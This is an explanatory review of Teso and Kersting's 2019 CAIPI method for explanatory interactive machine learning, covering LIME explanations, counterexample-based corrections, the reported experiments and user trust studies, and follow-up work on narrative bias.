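# Teso and Kersting's "Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning" (2019): the CAIPI method, its evidence and its influence

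## What problem did the paper set out to solve?

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) is a seven-page conference paper by the computer scientists Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting. It concerns machine-learning systems that learn by asking a person for labels, such as whether an email is spam or a leaf is diseased. Teso and Kersting proposed that such a system should also show the person its prediction and which parts of the input led to it, and that the person should be able to correct both. They called this general approach explanatory interactive learning, or XIL, and built one method that follows it, CAIPI, which turns a person's corrections of explanations into extra training examples.

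Teso worked at the time in the computer science department of KU Leuven in Belgium, and Kersting in the computer science department and the Centre for Cognitive Science of the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany. The paper appeared at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in Honolulu on 27 and 28 January 2019. A first version had gone online in May 2018 as *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018). The paper started from the question of why anyone would trust a model just because they helped to train it, a question the older title puts more bluntly.

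### What the person labelling cannot see

CAIPI builds on active learning, a way of training a model when labels are expensive. The common "pool-based" form starts with a small set of labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. Each round, the algorithm picks one example from the pool, called the query, and a person labels it. The algorithm then adds the example to the training set and refits the model, repeating the process until it reaches the query limit or the model is good enough. To get the best model from the fewest labels, the algorithm tries to pick informative examples. One popular rule is to pick the example the current model is least certain about.

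The person in this loop labels one example after another without ever learning what the model would have predicted, on what grounds, or how their last answer changed the model. In coactive learning, a related scheme, the system shows its own prediction and the user improves it where necessary. The user can then tell whether the prediction was right, but not why the model made it.

Teso and Kersting point out that showing predictions also creates a problem. An informative query is one where the model is uncertain and therefore probably wrong, so a user who judges the model by its queries would keep seeing errors even while its accuracy on ordinary examples improved. Good queries are therefore a poor guide to how far the model deserves trust. Teso and Kersting argue this without measuring it, though they cite earlier work by Tobias Schnabel and colleagues on the trade-off between informative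 queries and user satisfaction. Their remedy is to attach an explanation to each query. The queries are still no more typical, but the user can judge the explanation as well as whether the prediction is correct.

### Right for the wrong reasons

Correct predictions can make a bad model look good. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained such a model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. Snow is a confounder here, meaning a feature that goes with the label in the training data but is not what the label is about.

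The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct, but for the wrong reasons. Ten of the 27 students trusted the classifier before they saw explanations that highlighted the snow, and three trusted it afterward.

More labels of the same kind would not have fixed this model, because each additional wolf in snow, correctly labelled "wolf", fits the snow rule as well as the intended one. Confounders also occur when no experimenter has planted them. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), a follow-up to the AIES paper, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (including Teso and Kersting) report a network that recognised horses in a standard photo collection partly by a source tag in the bottom left corner.

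The contrasting phrase, "right for the right reasons", comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, who reserve it for a model whose learned rules generalise well and agree with what domain experts know. Teso and Kersting sort every round of interaction by it:

| Case | Prediction | Explanation | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for the right reasons | correct | correct | nothing |
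| Wrong for the wrong reasons | wrong | counted as wrong | the correct label |
| Right for the wrong reasons | correct | wrong | an explanation correction |

To correct an explanation, the user lists the components that it marks as relevant but the user considers irrelevant, such as the patches of snow. The paper's introduction describes a user who corrects both predictions and explanations, but in this protocol the user never corrects both in the same round. If the model gets the label wrong, the user corrects only the label.

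The table has no row for a model that is wrong for the right reasons. Teso and Kersting rule out that case by declaring the explanation "necessarily wrong" whenever the prediction is. That claim is too strong. A classifier could base its answer on a husky's ears and muzzle, as an expert would, and still call the dog a wolf because huskies resemble wolves. In the 2020 paper, Schramowski and colleagues soften the claim. They allow that the explanation "may provide some signal" about why the prediction failed, but for convenience they treat it as simply wrong and leave better use of it to future work.

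### How LIME explains one prediction

The wolf experiment and CAIPI both generate their explanations with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. CAIPI is named after the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes, in reference to LIME. LIME treats the classifier $f$ as a black box and measures how its output changes around a single input $x$.

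It begins by breaking the input into components that a person can recognise: words in a document, or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. An indicator $\psi_j(x)$ equals 1 if component $j$ is present and 0 if it is absent. LIME then makes a set $S$ of altered copies of $x$ by removing random subsets of the components (deleting some words, graying out some patches) and runs the classifier on every copy. Copies that stay closer to the original count for more. Their weight is $\pi_x(x') = \exp(-D(x,x')^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. To these outputs LIME fits a linear model $g(x') = \langle w, \psi(x')\rangle + b$ by weighted least squares:

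$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_{x' \in S} \pi_x(x')\,\bigl(f(x') - g(x')\bigr)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w \rVert_0 \le k$$

The expression $\lVert w \rVert_0$ counts the non-zero weights, and limiting it to $k$ means the explanation contains at most $k$ components. Without that limit, a document of several hundred words would yield several hundred weights, too many to take in. Finding the best $k$ components exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues first select $k$ components with the Lasso, a regression method that drives most weights to zero, and then compute their weights.

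A component with zero weight plays no part in the explanation. A positive $w_j$ means that the presence of component $j$ pushes the classifier toward the class it predicted, and a negative $w_j$ means that it pushes the classifier away from that class. Ribeiro and colleagues applied this method to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The words with nonzero weight included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, where such header words are no help, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%.

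LIME only approximates the classifier, and this matters more once people start correcting its explanations. If the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to $x$, no linear model describes it faithfully, and a user may object to a component on which the classifier hardly depends. Some behaviour can't be expressed in components at all. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that no selection of patches can explain a model that calls sepia-toned pictures "retro". Because the copies are random, two runs can also produce different explanations, so Teso and Kersting ran LIME ten times per prediction and kept the $k$ components that came up most often. An interactive loop also needs fast explanations. In 2016, explaining a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes. Teso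 and Kersting chose LIME for its simplicity, but XIL does not depend on it, and they name other local explainers that would work.

### The argument about trust

Teso and Kersting link explanations and corrections to trust through an account by Robert Hoffman and colleagues, who argued in 2013 that trust between people rests on perceived competence, benevolence, understandability and directability. Directability is the degree to which the person who trusts can quickly take control or exert influence when something goes wrong. Benevolence is left out because it often makes little sense to credit a machine with good or ill will. The XIL loop addresses the other three. The user can assess competence by following the model's predictions and explanations from round to round, the explanations are meant to make the model understandable, and the corrections make it directable.

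Standard active learning does badly by this measure because it shows the user neither its predictions nor its reasons, and the user can steer it only by providing labels. Coactive learning gives the user some evidence of the learner's competence. Explanation methods such as LIME help the user understand a model, but they usually describe a finished model that the user cannot change.

Teso and Kersting aim to "modulate" users' trust in the model rather than simply raise it. Users should come to trust the model more if they see its explanations settle on the right features, and less if the explanations stay wrong. The 2018 preprint develops this idea further, drawing on psychological work that treats trust as something people keep updating with experience. The argument relies on an analogy with trust between people, and the paper's small user study, in which students watched explanations but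 made no corrections, addresses only part of it.

The preprint also contains a caution that the conference version leaves out. Teso and Kersting concede there that a model's explanations "can be arbitrarily bad" early in training, when it fits its data poorly. Such explanations offer plenty to correct, but they can also draw the user's attention to irrelevant parts of the query and so spoil the feedback. They suggested showing explanations only after a number of initial rounds. The omission is a pity, because this is the only place where they consider that an explanation might make the user a worse teacher.

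### What earlier researchers had already built

Most of the ideas behind CAIPI existed before 2018. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had people label film reviews as positive or negative and highlight the phrases that justified each label. For each highlighted phrase, the researchers made a "contrast" copy of the review without it and required a support vector machine classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2% on the largest training set. Highlighting only roughly doubled the annotation time for three of four annotators, even though they marked five to eleven phrases per review on average. The annotators explained their labels to the model but received no explanations back.

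Research on user interfaces had explored the other direction, in which users respond to a model's explanations. In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) gave 13 students without a computing background printed emails, together with a classifier's choice of folder and its reasons, and invited them to write any feedback they liked in pen on paper. The researchers later worked some of that feedback into the learning algorithms offline. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) presented a working prototype, EluciDebug, that showed users which words had led it to file a message in a given folder and let them change the importance of those words directly. Users' understanding of the system was 52% higher than with a conventional one, and they corrected its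 mistakes up to twice as efficiently. EluciDebug is the nearest forerunner of XIL. Its main limit is that it was designed around naive Bayes, a simple classifier that keeps a separate probability for each word and so has an obvious place to put the user's adjustment, which a neural network lacks.

Ross and colleagues found a way to correct neural networks too. Someone first marks the irrelevant features in a mask $A$, where $A_{nd} = 1$ means that feature $d$ should not matter for example $n$. Training then minimises

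$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\Bigl(\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\Bigr)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2, \qquad s_n = \sum_k \log p_{nk}$$

Here $x_{nd}$ is the value of feature $d$ in training example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 if that example belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise. The probability the model gives class $k$ is $p_{nk}$, and $s_n$ is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all classes. The first sum is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and the last keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small. The middle sum is the input-gradient penalty. Its derivative measures how much $s_n$ would change if feature $d$ changed slightly, so the penalty grows when the model is sensitive to features that somebody has marked irrelevant, and only those features contribute to it. Ross and colleagues advise setting $\lambda_1$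 so that the first two sums are about the same size.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small gray square in one corner of each image. In the training images the shade of the square indicated the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images, compared with 96% on a test set of normal digits. When the squares were marked in $A$, the network recovered its normal accuracy. The method needs a differentiable model, so it can't be used with random forests, for example, and it assumes the mask is already available. They mention having people guide the model interactively, but only as future work.

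Given this earlier work, the claim to novelty has to be fairly specific. In the preprint, Teso and Kersting call CAIPI the first approach to use explanation corrections as an extra feedback channel without depending on a particular model or explainer. In the AIES version, they narrow this to the first *active learning* approach of that kind, and add that nobody in active learning had dealt with the "right for the wrong reasons" case. None of the four forerunners contradicts this narrower claim. Teso and Kersting also complain that earlier methods force the user and the model to share the same features. This is less fair, at least to Zaidan and colleagues, whose annotators highlighted plain text and did not need to know the classifier's features.

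The conclusion of the AIES paper goes further and calls CAIPI "the first explanatory interactive learning method". That is true only if explanatory interactive learning (XIL) means Teso and Kersting's own scheme. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), Teso, Stammer and colleagues later described explanatory debugging, the approach behind EluciDebug, as the first framework to make explicit use of explanations in interactive learning. CAIPI added generality, but this had a drawback that Ross and colleagues had already identified. A method that teaches by altering irrelevant features needs domain-specific rules for altering them, while the gradient penalty does not.

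## How does CAIPI turn a correction into training data, and did it work?

CAIPI is ordinary active learning with two additions. It attaches an explanation to each query, and it converts the user's correction of that explanation into synthetic training examples. The inputs are a small labelled set $L$, a pool of unlabelled examples $U$ and a budget of $T$ rounds. CAIPI treats the learner and the explainer as black boxes, so it needs only a way to fit a model, a way to choose a query and a way to explain a prediction. Teso and Kersting specify the loop in a short listing, which amounts to this:

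1. Fit a model $f$ to $L$.
2. Select a query $x$ from $U$.
3. Predict its label, $\hat{y} = f(x)$.
4. Explain the prediction. With LIME, this gives a weight $w_j$ for each component $j$ of the query.
5. Show the user the query, the prediction and the explanation.
6. Obtain the true label $y$ and an explanation correction $C$.
7. Build counterexamples from $C$.
8. Add $(x, y)$ and the counterexamples to $L$, and remove $x$ from $U$, along with any counterexample that happens to be in the pool.
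9. Refit $f$ and return to step 2, until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

This listing shows every round as the same, although what CAIPI learns from a round depends on the user's answer. Slany's (2025) doctoral thesis on CAIPI, *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, criticises the listing for not separating the cases and does so itself. If the prediction and the explanation are both right, CAIPI adds only the query with its predicted label to the training data. If the prediction is wrong, it adds only the query with the user's label. It adds counterexamples only when the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong.

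This restriction matters because active learning tends to select examples the model is unsure about. Many of the predictions on those examples will be wrong, and CAIPI then gains only a label, even if the explanation clearly highlights the snow behind the husky.

### From a correction to new examples

The correction is a set of components:

$$C = \{\, j : |w_j| > 0 \ \text{and the user believes component } j \text{ is irrelevant} \,\}$$

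Teso and Kersting mention that corrections could also concern the sign of a weight or the ranking of components, but they used only this form. It only lets the user mark components as irrelevant. A relevant component that the model overlooked can't enter $C$, and neither can an irrelevant one that the model uses but LIME fails to show. Ross and colleagues found gaps in LIME's explanations of very long newsgroup posts, where it left out many words that were significant according to a network's gradients.

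For every component $j$ in $C$, CAIPI makes $c$ copies of the query, where $c$ is a constant chosen for the application. Each copy keeps the label $\hat{y}$ and everything else about the query, but component $j$ changes in one of three ways:

- It takes a random value.
- It takes some alternative value, such as a different colour for a pixel.
- It takes the value that the same component has in another training example of the same class.

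The last option looks unsafe for the kind of data CAIPI is meant to repair. In the husky experiment, replacing a patch of snow with the corresponding patch from another wolf photograph would usually put snow back.

With $c$ copies for each of the $|C|$ components, a correction yields $c\,|C|$ new examples. If the user marks three patches as irrelevant and $c$ is 5, one correction produces 15 counterexamples. A hundred such rounds would add 1,600 examples to the training set (1,500 counterexamples plus the 100 queried examples), while plain active learning would add only the 100 queried examples. Teso and colleagues later named the extra storage as a drawback.

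The listing, however, numbers the counterexamples only from 1 to $c$, and Teso and Kersting's sudoku example randomises all the marked cells in every copy. Changing components one at a time can have a different effect from changing them together. Suppose a classifier assigns a post to the atheism class whenever it contains "Posting" or "Host", and the user marks both words. If each copy loses only one of them, the classifier still labels every copy correctly, so the copies don't teach it to stop relying on these words. A copy that loses both would reveal that reliance.

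### A linear example

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier with two features, of which only the first is relevant. The classifier has weights $(w_1, w_2)$ and no bias term, and its training set is a single positive example, $(1, 1)$. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the smallest weights that give this example a score of at least 1, the margin. Minimising $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ subject to $w_1 + w_2 \ge 1$ gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the classifier relies on both features equally. It then gives a new positive example, $(1, -2)$, a score of $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$ and wrongly labels it negative.

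Now the user marks the second feature as irrelevant, and CAIPI adds the counterexample $(1, -1)$, also labelled positive. This introduces a second constraint, $w_1 - w_2 \ge 1$. Adding the two constraints gives $w_1 \ge 1$, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are $(1, 0)$. The irrelevant feature now has zero weight, and the example $(1, -2)$ now scores 1.

Teso and Kersting give the general version of this argument. The direct remedy would be to require the weight vector to be orthogonal to the irrelevant feature, $\langle w, (0,1)\rangle = 0$, which is the same as setting $w_2$ to zero. Counterexamples approximate that requirement without touching the weights. Write $\phi(x)$ for the feature vector of $x$, and suppose that two copies $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{x}'$ with the same label both lie exactly on the margin. Their scores are then equal, so

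$$\langle w, \phi(\bar{x}) - \phi(\bar{x}') \rangle = 0$$

The copies differ only in the irrelevant feature, so their difference forces that feature's weight to zero. In the example, the original and its altered copy differ by $(0, 2)$, which gives $2w_2 = 0$.

The argument requires separable data, meaning that some linear classifier can get every training example right. If the data aren't separable, the SVM has to let some examples violate their constraints, with a penalty for each violation. The counterexamples may be among them, so training encourages orthogonality but no longer guarantees it.

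It also assumes that the copies lie on the margin, which depends on how CAIPI alters them. If CAIPI had produced $(1, 2)$, the old weights would already have given the copy a score of 1.5 and would not have changed. With $(1, 0.5)$, the smallest weights are $(0.8, 0.4)$, so the irrelevant feature loses influence but still has half the weight of the relevant one. Random alterations will include weak copies like these, which is one reason to make several. In a footnote to the preprint, Teso and Kersting suggest generating only counterexamples that would influence the current model, but leave this to future work.

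Finally, the label must not depend on the altered feature. If an example like $(1, -1)$ were really negative, the counterexample would be mislabelled, and CAIPI would train the classifier to ignore a feature it needs. For nonlinear models, the argument is only an analogy, and Slany found in simulations with random forests that more counterexamples were not always better.

### Decoy patches on pictures of clothing

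Teso and Kersting tested the method in three experiments with simulated users, programs that supply labels and corrections from a known ground truth. The first used Fashion-MNIST, 70,000 small pictures of clothing and accessories in ten classes. As in Decoy MNIST, they put a small patch in one corner of every picture, whose shade indicated the class in the training pictures only. They then compared small neural networks trained without corrections, with 1, 3 or 5 counterexamples per training picture, and with the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.

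| Correction | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| 1 counterexample per picture | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| 3 counterexamples per picture | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| 5 counterexamples per picture | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 89.8% | 85.3% |

Adding one counterexample per picture recovers 34 percentage points of test accuracy, and adding four more per picture recovers less than four points in total. Training accuracy falls, which is consistent with the network ignoring the patch, because the patch was an easy way to score well on the training pictures. The result is convincing evidence that training on altered copies can stop a network from relying on a known shortcut.

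The result is much weaker evidence about the interactive loop. Teso and Kersting call the setting "passive" because the network chose no queries. Every training picture received its counterexamples, which at $c = 5$ made the training set six times as large, and no user could correct tens of thousands of pictures one by one. The test also favoured the method, because randomising the patch in the training copies makes them resemble the test pictures, where the patch is random too. Teso and Kersting did not report how the same network performs on pictures without patches, a comparison Ross and colleagues had made for digits, so readers can't tell how much of the damage the corrections repaired.

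Counterexamples are about as accurate as the gradient penalty. Only the version with five counterexamples is more accurate, by half a percentage point, and the paper gives no measure of variation between runs. Teso and Kersting wrote that the accuracy of counterexamples "passes" that of the penalty. In their 2020 follow-up, Schramowski and colleagues called the two similar, which describes the results better. Matching the penalty is still useful, because counterexamples also work for models without gradients.

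### Two rules that labels cannot separate

The second experiment tested CAIPI in an active-learning loop. It used another task from Ross and colleagues, in which a classifier sorts 5 × 5 images where each pixel has one of four colours. Under the corner rule, an image is positive if its four corner pixels share a colour. Under the top-row rule, it is positive if the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. Every image in the data set satisfies both rules or neither, so the classifier cannot learn from labels alone which rule is meant.

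Teso and Kersting used each rule in turn as the target. LIME highlighted four pixels when the target was the corner rule and three when it was the top-row rule, and the simulated user marked every highlighted pixel that did not belong to the target rule. CAIPI then recoloured the marked pixels in every way compatible with the label. If the target is the corner rule, recolouring a pixel in the top row can produce an image that satisfies the corner rule and breaks the other one. The original data contain no images like this, which are needed to tell the two rules apart.

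Accuracy on the original data cannot show which rule a classifier has learned, so Teso and Kersting used two other measures. The first was the $F_1$ score of the highlighted pixels, which combines the share of highlighted pixels that are relevant with the share of relevant pixels that are highlighted. For the second, they split the learned weight vector into a part matching the ideal weights for the corner rule, a part matching those for the top-row rule, and a remainder.

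The effect of the corrections depended heavily on the type of SVM. They had little effect on a standard SVM, which keeps the sum of squared weights small (an L2 penalty), and the classifier went on using both rules. The corrections did work with an SVM that keeps the sum of the weights' absolute values small (an L1 penalty). Without corrections, this classifier leaned toward the top-row rule. Corrections toward the corner rule made it favor that rule instead, and corrections toward the top-row rule made it learn the top-row rule faster.

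The linear example helps to explain the difference. The squares of the weights sum to 0.5 for $(0.5, 0.5)$ and to 1 for $(1, 0)$, so an L2 penalty favours splitting the weight between two features that carry the same information. The absolute weights sum to 1 in both cases, so an L1 penalty favours neither, and a little extra evidence can decide between them. A single counterexample was enough to overcome the L2 penalty in that example, but the classifier had only two weights to adjust. In the colours task, each feature records whether two particular pixels match, so 25 pixels give 300 features. The L2 machine probably has enough other small weights to accommodate the counterexamples without giving up either rule. Teso and Kersting's own explanation is that the model is "not constrained enough".

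Teso and Kersting conclude that corrections work if the model can express the intended rule clearly. That condition is vaguer than it sounds, since they also say that the L2 machine can in principle represent both rules. It lacked a preference for simple rules. CAIPI is model-agnostic in that it can be applied to any classifier, but the user's corrections may have almost no effect on some of them.

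The starting preference also varies between learners. Ross and colleagues trained a neural network on this task, and it settled on the corner rule every time. They could switch it to the top-row rule by annotating about 1,000 images, or 50 if every training batch included some annotated ones. Teso and Kersting present their results as curves over the rounds and don't say how many corrections a switch takes.

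### Posts about atheism and Christianity

The third experiment used real newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. Ribeiro and colleagues had used the same posts to show that a classifier relied on words such as "Posting". Teso and Kersting trained a logistic regression classifier, querying the user about the posts whose predictions were least certain. Before training, they removed headers and footers and kept only the stems of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. This preparation, though sensible, removed the best-known confounders before the user could correct them.

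The simulated user also needed a list of relevant words, which came from a statistical feature-selection procedure rather than a person. The procedure picked about a fifth of the words, and the user marked as irrelevant any other word that LIME highlighted. With these corrections, the explanations matched the list better than without them, both on the queries and on held-out posts. The explanations therefore improved by the paper's measure, but a word can be statistically useful for telling the two groups apart without being a reason that a person would accept.

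Teso and Kersting also replaced the copying rule described above. To show that CAIPI is flexible, they generated the counterexamples by adapting the contrast examples of Zaidan and colleagues. For a positive review $x$ and a contrast copy $v$ that lacks one highlighted phrase, the original method requires $\langle w, x\rangle - \langle w, v\rangle \ge \mu$, so removing a phrase that matters must lower the score by at least $\mu$. CAIPI's users mark words that should not matter, which calls for roughly the opposite requirement. Teso and Kersting say only that they adapted the strategy to use the falsely relevant words. They therefore ran CAIPI's own copying rule inside an active-learning loop only on the 5 × 5 images.

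It is harder to tell whether the classifier's predictions improved. In the conference paper, Teso and Kersting report only explanation quality for this task and refer readers to the longer version for predictive performance. There, they plot it in an appendix without giving numbers or discussing the result. They claim in their abstract that the method boosts both predictive and explanatory power, but the numerical support for the predictive claim comes from the decoy experiment.

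### What a perfect user leaves untested

All three experiments assume that the user's labels are correct and that the corrections are "correct and complete", so the user strikes out every irrelevant component in the explanation and never a relevant one. Simulated annotators are standard in active learning and let researchers isolate the effect of the feedback. Teso and Kersting acknowledge in a footnote that real corrections may be incomplete or noisy, especially from non-experts. They suggest but do not test giving the counterexamples less weight in training.

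People often disagree about such judgments. When Zaidan and colleagues had two paid students highlight the phrases that justified a film review's label, 70% of the first student's phrases overlapped with the second's, but only 42% of the second's overlapped with the first's. Those students were picking out relevant phrases from scratch, which may be harder than rejecting irrelevant ones that a model has already highlighted. Still, if a user strikes out a relevant word by mistake, CAIPI generates $c$ misleading examples, and if the user misses an irrelevant word, the model can keep using it as a shortcut.

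The simulations also don't account for the time corrections take. They compare learners with and without corrections after the same number of rounds, although a user who checks explanations will get through fewer rounds in an hour. If correcting explanations doubled the time per example, as highlighting roughly did for most of Zaidan's annotators, CAIPI should be compared with an active learner that gets twice as many labels. The extra labels would not help on the colours task, which was designed that way, but they could make a difference on the newsgroup posts. In 2020, Schramowski and colleagues still listed the number of interactions needed as an open question. They also warned that even scientific experts do not always know the right reasons for a prediction.

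In the preprint, Teso and Kersting propose a "burn-in" period without explanations because early explanations can confuse users. They add in the method's defence that a user who sees no explanation may also overlook the relevant parts of a query, and that the harm depends on how much the user relies on what the model highlights. The listing includes no burn-in period, and experiments with perfect simulated users cannot show how long one should last, because such users are never confused.

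## Do explanations lead people to trust the right models?

Simulated users cannot show whether explanations help a person judge a model, so Teso and Kersting also gave a questionnaire to 17 undergraduates from an introductory deep learning course. The questionnaire described a machine that learned to sort 3 × 3-pixel black-and-white images by asking an annotator for labels. The students knew that the correct rule was to label an image positive if both top corners were white and negative otherwise.

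The students followed the machine through three sessions of five rounds each. In every round they saw an image, the machine's prediction and the annotator's label. These were identical in all three sessions, with the first three predictions wrong and the last two right. Only the explanations differed. The first session had none, while the other two highlighted the two pixels that mattered most to each prediction. In the second session the highlights settled on the top corners from the fourth round onward, and in the third they never did. After each session the students answered three questions:

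| "Yes" answers out of 17 | No explanations | Explanations reach the rule | Explanations miss the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system eventually learn to classify images correctly? | 11 (64.7%) | 13 (76.5%) | 5 (29.4%) |
| Did it eventually learn the correct rule? | 6 (35.3%) | 11 (64.7%) | 2 (11.8%) |
| Would you like to check it on 10 random images? | 14 (82.4%) | 12 (70.6%) | 7 (41.2%) |

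Keeping the predictions identical was a good choice, because the machine's accuracy can't account for the differences. Bad explanations even made students doubt that the machine classified images correctly, although it was as accurate as before. Teso and Kersting interpreted the low figure for further checks in the third session as confident distrust, meaning that the students had already seen enough to decide. They concluded that explanations "appropriately" drive trust.

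Teso and Kersting report no significance tests, but their totals allow a rough one based only on the students who changed their answer between two sessions. If the explanations made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely. Five more students believed that the machine had learned the rule when good explanations were added. Even if those five were the only ones who changed their minds, a result this one-sided would occur by chance one time in 16, which misses the usual threshold of one in 20. Between the sessions with good and bad explanations, at least nine students went from yes to no and at most two went from no to yes. A difference that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time at most. So the students probably did react differently to good and bad explanations, but the study does not establish that good explanations work better than none.

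The setup also favored a positive result. Every student saw all three sessions, apparently in the same order, and could easily have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The students knew the exact rule and could check the two highlighted pixels against it, whereas a doctor looking at a highlighted scan has no such rule. They only watched while a fictional annotator supplied the labels, and nobody corrected an explanation, so the study could not test whether being able to steer a model makes people trust it.

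### A larger study with random assignment

Schramowski and colleagues redesigned the study for their 2020 paper. Franziska Herbert, who ran it as part of a master's thesis, recruited 106 people through Facebook and a forum for computer science students in Darmstadt. The task and the rule were the same, but each participant now saw only one version, chosen at random. No explanations were shown to 33 participants, while 36 saw explanations that matched the correct rule from the sixth image onward, and 37 saw explanations that matched a wrong rule from the twelfth image onward. Under the wrong rule, an image was positive if the two top right pixels were white.

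Each participant saw 30 images in three blocks of ten. The machine's accuracy was 50% in the first block, 70% in the second and 100% in the third, though a figure caption in the paper gives 75% for the second. After each block, participants rated how much they trusted that the AI had learned the correct rule. At the end, they answered the Trust in Automation questionnaire, an established survey, on a five-point scale.

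Questionnaire scores differed between the groups (F(2,99) = 10.10, p < .001). The published figures imply a partial eta-squared, a measure of how strongly scores were associated with group, of about 0.17. People who saw wrong explanations trusted the machine less than those who saw correct ones (p = .0003) or none (p = .0016). The researchers report no significant difference between correct explanations and no explanations. Trust in the learned rule rose between the first and last blocks among people who saw correct explanations or none, but not significantly among those who saw wrong ones (p = .20), even though the machine ended with ten correct predictions in a row.

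This study is much better evidence than the first, and it shifts the emphasis to wrong explanations, which lower trust even when the predictions are perfect. Correct explanations add little to the trust that a run of correct predictions already produces. Schramowski and colleagues suggest that correct explanations may raise trust earlier, while accuracy is still low, but the tests they report compare blocks within each group, not the groups with each other at an early block. As in the first study, the participants made no corrections.

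### Confident mistakes that the queries miss

Both studies fixed the examples in advance, whereas in active learning the algorithm chooses them. In *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) argued that this choice can itself mislead the user. They warned that explanations focused on individual queries "may oversell the predictor", a problem they called narrative bias. Teso and Kersting had the opposite worry in 2019, that difficult queries would make a good model look bad.

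Overselling comes from "unknown unknowns", regions where a classifier is wrong but confident. An algorithm that queries the examples with the least certain predictions will rarely pick one from such a region. Popordanoska and colleagues illustrated this with 100 red points in 25 clusters, arranged in a five-by-five grid, and 941 blue points spread between them. A training set of about ten of these points has points from only a few red clusters, so the classifier confidently labels the rest of the space blue. Its least certain predictions lie around the edges of those few clusters, so the algorithm queries points there. The classifier soon predicts well in that area, and the user sees a series of correct predictions with sensible explanations while most of the red clusters remain undiscovered.

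Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, a fuller paper from later that year, gave narrative bias a formula:

$$\text{NB} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(x_t) \;-\; R_T, \qquad R_T = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,[L_T(x)]$$

Here $x_t$ is the query in round $t$, and $L_t(x_t)$ is the loss on it, for instance 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The first term is the average error the user has seen over $T$ rounds. The second, $R_T$, is the expected error of the final model on examples from the true distribution $P$.

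Suppose a user sees ten queries and the model gets one wrong, so the average loss is 0.1. If the final model is wrong on 30% of all examples, the narrative bias is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. The model looks 90% accurate to the user but is only 70% accurate. If the model had instead missed five of the ten queries and ended with an error rate of 20%, the bias would be +0.3, and the model would have looked less accurate than it was.

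The formula compares the whole history of the queries with the final model, so a model that improves steadily will seem undersold even if the queries are a fair sample. In their experiments, Popordanoska and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing queries and test data at the same round. They also replaced losses with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 (higher is better), so overselling is positive in their results.

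On the red and blue points, uncertainty-based active learning had a narrative bias of 0.34. On 12 of 15 standard data sets, however, the bias was negative, so the queries made the model look worse than it was. The bias became positive on all 15 only after the researchers planted clusters of flipped labels and gave them extra weight. Some of those values are far above 1, which is impossible for a difference between two F1 scores, so only their direction is informative. Both worries are therefore justified, and which one applies depends on whether the data contain large regions where the model is confidently wrong, which is hard for a user to know beforehand.

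### Letting the person look for mistakes

Popordanoska and colleagues proposed a remedy called explanatory guided learning, in which the person, instead of the system, chooses the examples. In each round, the system summarises the whole classifier in a global explanation, such as a short list of rules. The person looks for a rule that seems wrong and supplies an example that contradicts it. The system adds the example to the training set, refits the classifier and produces a new summary. One rule, extracted from data on hepatitis patients, predicted death for patients aged between about 39 and 48 with an alkaline phosphate level above 73. A doctor could judge that rule without reviewing patients one at a time.

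With a simulated user, the method reached an F1 score of 0.70 on the red and blue points, compared with 0.52 for uncertainty-based active learning. On the standard data sets it did about as well as the alternatives, though it was worse on a few. Its narrative bias on the red and blue points was a favorable −0.69, but this follows almost directly from the design. The simulated user picks examples that the classifier gets wrong, so the score on those examples is close to zero. The result shows that the summaries helped the program find mistakes, but no people took part, so it doesn't show that a person reading them would form an accurate impression of the model.

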